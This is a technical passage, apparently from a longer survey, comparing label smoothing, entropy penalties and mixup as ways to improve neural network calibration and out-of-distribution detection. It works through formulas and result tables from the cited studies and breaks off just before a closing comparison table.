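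With 10 classes and ε = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The logit gap that produces these probabilities is ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91, or about 4.5. If the gap grows to 6, the confidence is 0.978 and the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is +0.068, so training lowers that logit.

With K classes and smoothing ε, the target gap is ln(1 + K(1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1, it is 2.9 with two classes and 9.1 with a thousand, although the target confidence falls only from 0.95 to 0.90.

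### The entropy penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, kept the one-hot labels and subtracted a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss:

−log p_y − β H(p)

Here H(p) is the same entropy that Miyato and colleagues combined with VAT, but with the opposite sign. Its gradient is simple:

∂H/∂z_k = p_k(−log p_k − H(p))

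The entropy H(p) is the average of −log p_k under the network's prediction, and −log p_k is larger for less likely classes. Raising the logit of class k increases the entropy if −log p_k is above this average and decreases it if −log p_k is below. The effect is also multiplied by p_k, so it is tiny for classes whose probability is already close to zero.

Pereyra and colleagues trace the idea to the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Under this principle, one chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those compatible with what one knows, because any other would build in an assumption that the evidence does not support. Someone who knows only the list of classes would therefore assign the same probability to every class. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, had rewarded entropy since the early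 1990s to stop programs from settling on one course of action too soon. Pereyra and colleagues tested this approach on large networks trained with labels.

The two-class case has an almost exact solution. Let z be the logit gap in favour of the correct class, so that its probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of the loss with respect to z is

(1 − p)(βpz − 1)

which is zero when pz = 1/β. With β = 0.1 the best gap is almost exactly 10, which gives a confidence of 0.99995. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 has its optimum at a gap of 2.9 and a confidence of 0.95. An entropy penalty would need a weight of about 0.36 to produce the same gap, so equal settings of the two methods do not mean equal strength. (The equation pz = 1/β also holds for more than two classes, if the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally.)

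The optimum at 10 is also very shallow. With β = 0.1, the loss there is only about 0.000005 lower than at infinite confidence. The factor 1 − p shrinks the derivative as confidence rises, so an overconfident prediction gets almost no correction. With label smoothing, the derivative instead approaches 0.05 as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing overconfident predictions towards lower confidence.

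### Two directions of one divergence

The entropy of a prediction p equals log K minus its KL divergence to the uniform distribution u. Subtracting β H(p) from the loss is therefore the same, apart from a constant, as adding β KL(p ‖ u). Label smoothing instead adds KL(u ‖ p). These penalties differ because the KL divergence is not symmetric, as the following values for two classes show.

| Confidence | KL(u ‖ p), label smoothing | KL(p ‖ u), entropy penalty |
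|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.9999 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| 0.999999 | 6.21 | 0.69 |

KL(u ‖ p) gives every class the same weight, so a single probability close to zero makes it very large. KL(p ‖ u) weights each class by its predicted probability, so classes with a probability close to zero contribute very little, and the total can't exceed log K.

Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, put both penalties into one family, indexed by a number α between 0 and 1:

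J_α = [H((1 − α)u + αp) − (1 − α)H(u) − αH(p)] / (α(1 − α))

The numerator compares the entropy of a mixture of u and p with the average of their separate entropies. As α approaches 0, J_α becomes the entropy penalty, and as α approaches 1, it becomes the label-smoothing penalty. Meister and colleagues trained translation systems with many combinations of α and β. The table gives results in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better).

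| Penalty | German–English (WMT) | German–English (IWSLT) | French–English (TED talks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 31.3 | 36.9 | 36.5 |
| Label smoothing, tuned | 31.7 | 37.2 | 37.5 |
| Entropy penalty, tuned | 31.6 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| Best member of the family | 32.0 | 37.5 | 37.6 |

Once tuned, the two methods performed about equally well. The usual ε = 0.1 was too weak, and the best label-smoothing penalties corresponded to an ε between 0.26 and 0.41. Scores depended largely on the average entropy of the trained model's predictions, regardless of which penalty produced it. Meister and colleagues concluded that there is nothing special about label smoothing, and advised against using it for text generation because its penalty is infinite if any word has zero probability. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, but label smoothing still keeps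 raising the probabilities of thousands of absurd next words.

### Why softer predictions help on familiar data

Label smoothing can also help when some training labels are wrong. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat" with a one-hot label, the loss keeps falling as the network's confidence in "cat" approaches 1, and fitting this label can worsen its predictions for similar dogs. With smoothing, the loss stops falling at a confidence of 0.91 in the ten-class example, so the wrong label distorts the network less. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (Chen, Ziyin and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of this benefit for partly mislabelled data. The theory predicts a single best value of ε, which the paper's experiments supported.

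*A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) cites Lukasik and colleagues, who attributed the benefit of label smoothing under label noise partly to label correction and partly to shrinking the weights. It also cites Wei and colleagues, who found that smoothing can hurt when a large share of the labels is wrong, because it flattens the estimated class probabilities too much.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) shows that label smoothing multiplies the best weights of a linear model by exactly 1 − ε when the model is trained with squared error to predict labels of −1 and +1. The intercept is not penalised in this setup, but it shrinks by the same factor. With ε = 0.1, every output moves 10% closer to zero and the predicted classes stay the same.

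Finite target gaps also counter the overfitting that Guo and colleagues observed on CIFAR-100. Once the network's prediction for a training example reaches the smoothed target, greater confidence no longer lowers the loss.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) examines how label smoothing affects a network's internal representations. The last layer has a weight vector for each class, which the paper calls a template, and computes each logit by comparing the template with the representation of the input. If the templates have about the same length, a higher logit means that the representation is closer to that template. Label smoothing gives all wrong classes the same target value, so training moves each representation close to the correct class's template and equally far from the others.

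*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) plotted the representations of three classes at a time. The training images formed broad clusters when the network was trained with one-hot labels, and much tighter clusters at the corners of a regular triangle when it was trained with smoothing. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) connects this to neural collapse, a pattern late in training in which the examples of each class converge on one point and the points for different classes become evenly spaced. Networks trained with smoothing approached this pattern faster and came closer to it.

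On CIFAR-100, Müller and colleagues found that test images from a tightly clustered class spread out towards the centre of the plot, covering the full range of confidences. So the network's confidence could still vary with the difficulty of new images from the same source, even though the training images had collapsed into tight clusters.

The tight clusters discard information. A network trained with one-hot labels on ImageNet placed some poodles nearer than others to the tench, a kind of fish, and smoothing nearly erased these differences. This loss harms distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead had a lower error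 of 0.59%, but its student's error rose to 0.91%. The same loss of detail can make mistakes and unfamiliar inputs harder to recognise.

### Early results on accuracy and calibration

Szegedy and colleagues first used label smoothing on ImageNet, where ε = 0.1 modestly lowered the error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%. Pereyra and colleagues then compared label smoothing with the entropy penalty on six standard benchmarks.

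| Benchmark | Neither | Label smoothing | Entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, error | 1.28% | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% |
| Penn Treebank text, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |
| TIMIT speech, phoneme error | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% |
| Wall Street Journal speech, word error | 14.2% | 11.3% | 12.7% |

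Both methods helped most on speech. The differences on MNIST and translation were about the size of the random variation between runs, and the entropy penalty's advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared when training also used shifted and flipped copies of the images. The best weight β for the entropy penalty ranged from 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to 2.5 on translation. On MNIST it was 1.0, which gives an ideal confidence of about 0.48 on a training digit, from the condition pz = 1/β. The best label smoothing setting on MNIST, 0.1, gives an ideal confidence of 0.91. The two methods had nearly the same error rate despite these different targets, which suggests that accuracy depends only loosely on the network's confidence.

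Pereyra and colleagues did not measure calibration. Müller and colleagues did, and also tried temperature scaling.

| Data and network | ECE, one-hot labels | ECE, one-hot labels and temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% (ε = 0.1) |
| English–German, Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% (ε = 0.1) |

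Label smoothing removed most of the calibration error in two of the three cases and half of it in the other, but temperature scaling reduced the error slightly more each time and required no retraining. Accuracy changed little, rising from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and staying at 80.9% on ImageNet.

Temperature scaling after training gave the same benefit as label smoothing, except in translation. There, label smoothing improved the BLEU score more, even though it made the average log-probability of the correct words worse. Better calibration therefore explains only part of the improvement. All these tests used new data from the same source as the training data, so they support the claim that label smoothing helps with interpolation, but they did not test extrapolation.

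### Fine-tuned language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, so each prediction is a classification with tens or hundreds of thousands of classes. After initial training, developers usually continue with instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning makes models overconfident, and that smoothing the labels during this step prevents much of the overconfidence.

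They tuned three open models on three instruction datasets and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The table gives results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, for models tuned on two of the datasets. Each cell gives the value without smoothing, then with ε = 0.1.

| Model | Tuning data | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 57.9% → 59.0% | 13.4% → 9.4% |
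| LLaMA3-8B | Alpaca | 63.8% → 63.6% | 11.3% → 7.3% |
| Gemma2-2B | Alpaca | 52.8% → 53.2% | 34.3% → 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 60.2% → 60.2% | 7.1% → 1.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | OpenHermes | 65.4% → 64.6% | 3.8% → 1.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | OpenHermes | 54.1% → 54.2% | 35.3% → 1.6% |

The ECE fell in every reported combination of model, tuning data and test, and accuracy rarely changed by more than a percentage point.

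Smoothing helped much less in some small models. Among LLaMA3 models, the improvement was clear at 8 billion parameters and slight at 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on the entropy of a model's predictions. The width of a model's last layer limits the size of its logits, so a narrow model with a large vocabulary cannot concentrate its probability as sharply. Such a model may have little overconfidence for smoothing to correct.

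With 256,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, the formula for the target gap shows that the correct token's logit must exceed all the others by about 14.7 before the model reaches its target confidence of 0.9. If a model's logits can't spread that far, there is little confidence above the target for smoothing to restrain.

However, Gemma2-2B is a small model with a vocabulary of that size, and smoothing improved it the most. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the cap on logits in the Gemma 2 models, which they say allows small models to become overconfident. This explanation is hard to follow because a cap on the logits would normally limit confidence. The improvement is clear from the measurements, but the explanation for which models benefit is less certain.

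Label smoothing can also use a lot of memory in language models with large vocabularies, because its loss depends on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens in Gemma2-2B, a standard implementation used 28 gigabytes to compute the loss and its gradients. A program that works through the vocabulary in blocks does the same computation in about 1.2 gigabytes.

A follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the benefit extends to languages that are rare or absent in the tuning data. It used translated exam questions in 42 languages (GlobalMMLU) and a harder set in 29 languages (MMLU-ProX). The table shows the average ECE for models tuned on OpenHermes.

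| Model and test | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, GlobalMMLU | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B, GlobalMMLU | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GlobalMMLU | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Gemma2-2B, MMLU-ProX | 4.0% | 17.1% | 8.7% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-ProX | 15.0% | 13.2% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-ProX | 14.3% | 15.9% | 15.3% |

On GlobalMMLU, label smoothing undid most or all of the damage that tuning did to calibration. In Yoruba, which does not occur in the tuning data, ordinary tuning raised confidence without raising accuracy, and smoothing reduced this overconfidence. Smoothing helped less on the harder test, and Llama-3.1-8B remained badly calibrated with or without it.

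These results count against the strong reading of Hafner and colleagues' claim, that such methods do nothing for uncertainty away from the training data. Calibration improved on exam questions and in other languages, although the tuning data consisted of instructions and responses. But the models had been trained on a great deal of varied text before tuning, and the experiments tested only questions that had a correct answer among their options.

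### Choosing the amount of smoothing

A fixed ε can easily be too large. In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues varied ε on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Smoothing ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.0% | 65.8% | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| ECE | 3.7% | 3.2% | 6.5% | 12.1% | 18.0% |

Accuracy stayed about the same while the calibration error grew almost fivefold, presumably because the network became underconfident. A developer who chose ε by accuracy alone could miss the increase in calibration error.

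Liu and colleagues point out that label smoothing and the entropy penalty both favour equal logits. In label smoothing, the penalty KL(u ‖ p) differs by at most log K from the average gap between the largest logit and the others. It therefore keeps pushing the logits together even when the gaps are already reasonable, and only the cross-entropy term counteracts this. Their alternative, margin-based label smoothing, penalises a gap only where it exceeds a margin m, usually 6 or 10. On CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer network, it lowered the ECE to 1.2%, compared with 2.8% for ordinary smoothing and 5.9% for one-hot labels.

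In the same experiments, an entropy penalty with weight 0.1 had inconsistent effects. It nearly halved the ECE of the 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 but barely changed that of a 101-layer network. On a collection of newsgroup messages, the ECE was 23.0% with the penalty and 22.8% without it, while label smoothing reduced it to 8.1%. One would expect the penalty to have a weak effect, because its optimum lies at a gap near 10 and is almost flat.

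A more recent approach varies the smoothing from one example to the next. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, set the strength for training example i to

ε_i = 2ε · σ(b·g_i·c_i)

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which lies between 0 and 1, so ε_i lies between 0 and 2ε. The number c_i measures the total activation in the network's last hidden layer, relative to a running average over recent examples. Bahavan and colleagues use it as an indicator of confidence because softmax probabilities tend to bunch up near 1 during training. A small additional network sets g_i to +1 or −1. With +1, high-activation examples get more smoothing, which counters overconfidence. With −1 they get less, which counters underconfidence. The constant b controls how strongly ε_i responds.

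They applied this both to ordinary and to margin-based smoothing. The table gives the ECE with a 50-layer network.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 5.9% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Entropy penalty | 3.0% | 12.3% | 4.0% |
| Label smoothing, fixed | 3.6% | 5.4% | 2.6% |
| Label smoothing, adaptive | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Margin-based smoothing, fixed | 1.2% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
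| Margin-based smoothing, adaptive | 1.1% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| One-hot labels and temperature scaling | 3.7% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Adaptive smoothing improved on the fixed version in every column, with almost no change in average accuracy. The results were less uniform with a 101-layer network, where making ordinary smoothing adaptive made it worse on Tiny-ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, where the ECE rose from 6.1% to 7.5%. Temperature scaling was still the best method on CIFAR-100 for both networks.

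The low calibration errors on CIFAR-10 also depend on how one groups the predictions. Adaptive margin-based smoothing had an error of 1.1% with groups covering equal ranges of confidence, but 3.2% with groups containing equal numbers of predictions. Bahavan and colleagues report that fixed smoothing worsened the detection of unseen classes and that their method recovered some of the loss.

### Only training inputs enter the loss

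Adaptive or not, all of these losses have the form

(1/n) Σ_i [loss for label y_i at x_i + penalty on the prediction at x_i]

Label smoothing and entropy penalties affect how confident the network becomes at the training inputs but, as with plain cross-entropy, the loss has no term for any other input. Suppose two cat-or-dog classifiers give the same probabilities on every training image, but when shown a bicycle, one gives cat and dog equal probability while the other is 99.99% confident that it is a cat. They have the same loss, whatever the value of the smoothing parameter ε or the penalty weight β.

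Hanselle and colleagues show the same limit with a framework for comparing robust training methods. In this framework, a method can change the distribution of the training data, and it can also prepare for a set of other distributions that might occur in use. Label smoothing changes the labels in the training distribution but doesn't prepare for any other distribution.

Under Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle, a model should spread its probability evenly over the classes when the training data contain no information about an input. But the entropy penalty applies only at the training inputs. At any other input, the network's confidence depends on how its learned function extends there.

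## Mixup and the dispute over its uncertainty estimates

Label smoothing and entropy penalties change the target at each training input but add no new inputs. Mixup also adds new inputs, because it trains the network on blends of two examples and their labels. Researchers disagree about whether this improves uncertainty estimates away from the data. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) reported better calibration and better detection of unfamiliar inputs. *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that mixup usually made unfamiliar images harder to detect.

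### Vicinal risk and the mixup algorithm

Ordinary training minimises the empirical risk, the average loss over the training examples. In 2000, Chapelle, Weston, Bottou and Vapnik proposed instead minimising the vicinal risk, the average loss over made-up examples drawn from a distribution in the vicinity of each training example. One distribution they used was a Gaussian centred on each input, with the label unchanged, which amounts to training with input noise.

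*mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that such methods treat everything near an example as belonging to its class, and so don't model how examples of different classes relate. Its algorithm fills in the space between examples.

1. Draw a weight λ between 0 and 1 from the distribution Beta(a, a).
2. Pair each example in the current batch with a random partner from the same batch.
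3. Blend the inputs, x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j, and the labels, ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j.
4. Adjust the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy between ỹ and the prediction at x̃.

The loss on one blend is therefore

−λ log p(y_i | x̃) − (1 − λ) log p(y_j | x̃)

The setting a controls how strongly the examples mix. With a = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. With a = 0.2, about two thirds of draws give one of the two images at least 90% of the weight. As a approaches zero, mixup turns into ordinary training.

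Suppose λ is 0.7 and the pair is a cat and a dog. A pixel with brightness 0.8 in the cat photograph and 0.2 in the dog photograph gets brightness 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The label becomes 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 on this blend, the loss is 1.39. If it gives 0.7, the loss is 0.61, the lowest possible value. With the one-hot label "cat", 0.99 would give a lower loss than 0.7.

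Mixup adds little computation and often improves accuracy. It reduced the test error of Zhang and colleagues' 18-layer network from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network's error fell from 23.6% to 22.1%. Mixup also makes wrong labels harder to memorise. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, the final test error was 44.6% with ordinary training and 12.7% with very strong mixing (a = 32). For recognising spoken commands, mixup improved a larger network but made a small one slightly worse. Blending three or more examples brought no further gain, and blending only examples of the same class did not produce the improvement.

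Zhang and colleagues also argued that linear behaviour between training examples should reduce erratic predictions outside them, which is close to a claim about extrapolation. But they took their measurements at blends of CIFAR-10 images, where the mixup-trained network more often predicted one of the two classes in the blend and its predictions changed less steeply.

### How mixup acts as a regulariser

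Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, showed that mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on altered data with added noise. Let θ be the larger of λ and 1 − λ, so that each blend counts as a disturbed copy of its heavier ingredient. Let θ̄ be the average of θ, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of all training inputs and labels. The altered examples are

x′_i = x̄ + θ̄(x_i − x̄)
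y′_i = ȳ + θ̄(y_i − ȳ)

Mixup moves every input towards the average input and every label towards the average label, then adds random noise with mean zero to both.

If the K classes are equally common, each entry of ȳ is 1/K, and the altered label is exactly a smoothed label with ε = 1 − θ̄. For a = 0.2, ε is about 0.10, the usual setting for label smoothing. It rises to about 0.16 for a = 0.4 and 0.25 for a = 1. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues found poor calibration when ε was 0.2 or more, so we could expect strong mixing to cause similar trouble.

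The comparison is imperfect because mixup attaches the smoothed label to a shrunken input. Test images are not shrunk, so the network's confidence on them depends on how its function extends from the blended images to clean ones. Carratino and colleagues recommend shrinking the test images in the same way, a one-line change that improved both accuracy and calibration in their experiments.

The noise adds a penalty on slopes. Take squared error and a network with one output f, and write δ for the noise in the input and η for the noise in the label. Expanding to second order, as Bishop did for input noise, turns the average loss on one example into

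(f(x′) − y′)² + average of (∇f(x′)·δ − η)² + a curvature term

With input noise alone, η is zero and the penalty is lowest when f is flat. In mixup the label moves with the input, so the penalty is lowest when f changes at the same rate as the labels. Between a dog labelled 0 and a cat labelled 1, the loss penalises both a sudden jump and a nearly flat function. Ordinary classifiers tend to jump, so mixup usually makes the slope gentler.

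The noise δ is built entirely from differences between training inputs. If every training photograph has the same black border, every blend has that border too, and the mixup loss does not constrain how the network responds to a red border. Gaussian input noise would at least change the border pixels slightly. Mixup is therefore a data-dependent regulariser that constrains the network only along directions in which the training data vary.

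Linjun Zhang and co-authors reached a related result in 2021. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) summarises this line of work as showing that training on mixed examples approximately minimises a regularised loss and limits the model's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random labels. This limit bounds the error on new data from the same source, but not on data from elsewhere. *MixupE* (2022) extends the expansion beyond second order and finds that mixup implicitly regularises directional derivatives of every order.

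### Manifold intrusion and wrong labels

A blended label is right only if the correct probabilities change linearly between the two examples. Suppose class A has examples at −1 and +1 on a line, and class B has one at 0. An even blend of the two A examples lands at 0 with the label A, which contradicts the real B example there. This is called manifold intrusion, a class's manifold being the thin region of input space that its real examples occupy. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) derives the optimal classifier for the mixup loss and gives an example in which mixup training fails to minimise the ordinary training loss. Under mild conditions on the data, mixup training does minimise that loss.

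Exact collisions should be uncommon among photographs, since a cat laid over a dog seldom looks like a third animal. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, studied the broader problem of blends that fall outside the manifolds of both original classes. They derived a lower bound on the probability that a blend's label is wrong, in the sense that its most probable class differs from the true one:

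P(wrong label) ≥ min(λ, 1 − λ) · W / R

Here W is a distance between the two classes and R measures the size of the input space. The bound is highest for equal blends of two very different classes.

To check this on photographs, they made 10,000 blends of CIFAR test images and gave them to an ordinarily trained network. The farther apart the two original images were, the less often the network predicted either of their classes. They also trained some networks with mixup on only the closer half of the possible pairs, and others on only the more distant half. The networks trained on closer pairs were better calibrated.

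Mixup can disturb calibration even without any collision. Hanselle and colleagues consider inputs at −1 and +1, where a quarter and three quarters of the labels are positive. A logistic model with slope log 3 reproduces these frequencies exactly, so it is calibrated at both points. They prove that this model does not minimise the mixup loss with a = 1. The average label of the blends follows a straight line between the two points, which the logistic curve cannot match, and the best fit has a lower slope. The harm in this example is tiny. If both inputs are equally common, the model's probability at +1 drops from 0.750 to about 0.748. A deep network can depart much further from the right answer, so the size of the effect there has to be measured by experiment.

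### Evidence for better calibration and detection

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested mixup on several datasets of small photographs, on ImageNet and on text. The results below are for an 18-layer network.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, a = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
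| Mixup, a = 1 | 96.0% | 10% | 79.5% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.5% | 8.9% | 79.1% | 6.6% |
| Entropy penalty | 95.6% | 4.6% | 78.5% | 60% |

Mild mixing slightly improved calibration, and strong mixing made it much worse by leaving the network underconfident. Accuracy was nearly the same at both strengths. (The 60% in the last row looks like a misprint but may well be right. The penalty's weight there was 1.0, which by the condition pz = 1/β makes the ideal confidence on a training image only about 0.28.)

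The gains carried over to harder settings. On ImageNet, mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing on a 101-layer network, but not on a 50-layer one. Sentences can't be meaningfully averaged word by word, so for text Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the lists of numbers that represent the words, and calibration improved on all three collections they tried. Over 1,000 passes through the CIFAR data, networks with ordinary training fitted the training set completely, while those with mixup kept a low calibration error throughout.

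They also tested whether the calibration benefit came from blending the images or blending the labels. In one set of experiments, they blended the images as before but gave each blend the one-hot label of the image with the larger weight, and the benefit disappeared. They concluded that training on hard labels contributes to overconfidence, since a soft label keeps the largest logit from growing far beyond the others.

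Bouniot and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with a 34-layer network and got a less tidy result. The table gives their ECE.

| Mixing strength | CIFAR-10, images and labels | CIFAR-10, images only | CIFAR-100, images and labels | CIFAR-100, images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 3.7% | 3.7% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| a = 0.1 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| a = 0.5 | 6.9% | 2.2% | 8.1% | 10.5% |
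| a = 1 | 12.3% | 1.9% | 11.9% | 9.9% |

Here, blending only the images did improve calibration. Blending the labels as well improved it further with a = 0.1, especially on CIFAR-100, but worsened it on both datasets with a = 1. Soft labels lower confidence, so whether they improve calibration depends on how overconfident the model was without them.

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They then tested it on two kinds of unfamiliar input, ImageNet photographs of other classes and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images.

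| Method | AUROC, unseen ImageNet classes | AUROC, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.57% | 73.28% |
| Mixup, a = 0.4 | 83.28% | 95.93% |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Averaging over dropout | 78.93% | 70.57% |

Mixup was the best method in both tests, by a modest margin for photographs and a wide one for noise. The row for temperature scaling is odd because AUROC falls from 80.57% to 56.2%. Thulasidasan and colleagues say this happens because scaling lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar data alike. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which scaling usually changes very little, so a fall this large would need some further explanation.

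They also tested the networks outside the convex hull of the training data, where no blend can lie. They moved an image in a random direction, in steps of increasing size. The ordinary network lost confidence at first, then quickly regained it farther out. The temperature-scaled version lost confidence after even very small steps. With mixup, confidence declined gradually, roughly in line with accuracy. At the largest step they describe, the mixup network still classified about 25% of images correctly, while the ordinary network was at chance, 10%.

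This is evidence that mixup can improve confidence outside the region it trains on, and it counts against the strong reading of Hafner and colleagues' claim. But moving in a random direction in pixel space just adds noise, so the test extends the good result on Gaussian noise and gives little information about confidence on bicycles. A finite step also doesn't establish what happens in the limit. Thulasidasan and colleagues noted that their tests on unfamiliar data used two datasets and one architecture.

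### Evidence for worse detection

The table shows Pinto and colleagues' results for a 28-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs. They used Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (images of house numbers) as unfamiliar data.

| Measure | Standard | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary test images | 96.14% | 97.01% | 97.46% |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 76.60% | 81.68% | 83.13% |
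| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 88.61% | 83.17% | 89.63% |
| AUROC, SVHN | 96.00% | 87.53% | 96.72% |
| AUROC, Tiny-ImageNet | 86.44% | 84.02% | 90.19% |

Mixup made the network more accurate on familiar images and much more accurate on corrupted ones, but it also made all three kinds of unfamiliar image harder to detect. The chance that a random SVHN house number scores as more familiar than a random CIFAR-10 image rose from 4% to over 12%.

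They repeated the detection tests with a 50-layer network and with CIFAR-100 as the training set, which makes twelve comparisons in all. Mixup lowered AUROC in eleven of them and raised it by a quarter of a point in the other. On ImageNet, mixup made almost no difference, but detection there was close to chance with every method.

Pinto and colleagues argue that mixup makes unfamiliar inputs harder to distinguish from familiar ones because the network tends to give high-entropy predictions for both. The mixing weight λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network almost never trains on a clean image with a one-hot label, and it learns to give smoothed predictions even for familiar inputs. They took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes and made twenty evenly spaced blends of each pair. The ordinary network's predictions had low entropy for almost all the blends, while the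 mixup network's had high entropy for almost all of them, even those close to the original images.

The entropy measurements are convincing, but the explanation is incomplete. With a = 0.3, the value used on CIFAR, about 28% of draws give one image at least 99% of the weight, so the network does train on many nearly clean images with nearly one-hot labels. An equal drop in confidence on all inputs would leave AUROC unchanged, so mixup must also reduce the difference in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs relative to the spread within each group.

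A network is underconfident if the temperature that best calibrates it is below 1. For their 28-layer network with mixup, this temperature was 0.73 on CIFAR-10, which fits their account, but 1.09 on CIFAR-100, where the network was still slightly overconfident. Mixup also harmed detection on CIFAR-100, though less than on CIFAR-10, so underconfidence can't be the whole cause.

### RegMixup

The remedy that Pinto and colleagues propose is to keep the ordinary loss and add mixup to it:

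−log p(y_i | x_i) + η · (mixup loss at x̃)

RegMixup usually sets η to 1. The clean term rewards high confidence at real images, so accuracy no longer depends on the blends resembling real images. Plain mixup works best with weak mixing. On CIFAR-100, its validation accuracy fell from 81.1% at a = 0.3 to 78.4% at a = 20. RegMixup works best with a between 10 and 20. At a = 20, about two thirds of λ draws fall between 0.42 and 0.58, and nearly every blend is a heavy overlay of two images.

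The network then learns to be confident at both ends of the line between two images and uncertain in the middle. Pinto and colleagues call this an entropy barrier. RegMixup had a higher AUROC than standard training in all twelve comparisons on CIFAR. The largest gain was for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where AUROC rose from 79.7% to 89.3%. RegMixup takes about 1.5 times as long as standard training, compared with 1.2 times for plain mixup. An ensemble of five ordinary networks did better in several of the tests, including CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but it took five times the compute.

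RegMixup resembles the noise contrastive prior of Hafner and colleagues in that both add a separate loss term that encourages uncertainty at artificial inputs, but their targets differ. The label for an even blend of a cat and a dog is split between two classes and has entropy 0.69, whereas an even spread over ten classes has entropy 2.30. The blends also all lie between training examples, so the loss doesn't require uncertainty on an image of a house number. The improvement on such images is a useful and fairly consistent side effect.

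CutMix, a relative of mixup, pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Adding a clean loss to CutMix lowered AUROC against SVHN from 92.3% to 89.5% for the 28-layer network, and made results worse in most of the other tests. The lack of clean examples matters for mixup, but adding them does not reliably improve detection with other ways of combining images.

### Why the two studies disagree

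The table sets the tests on unfamiliar data side by side, leaving out the ones on ImageNet that were close to chance.

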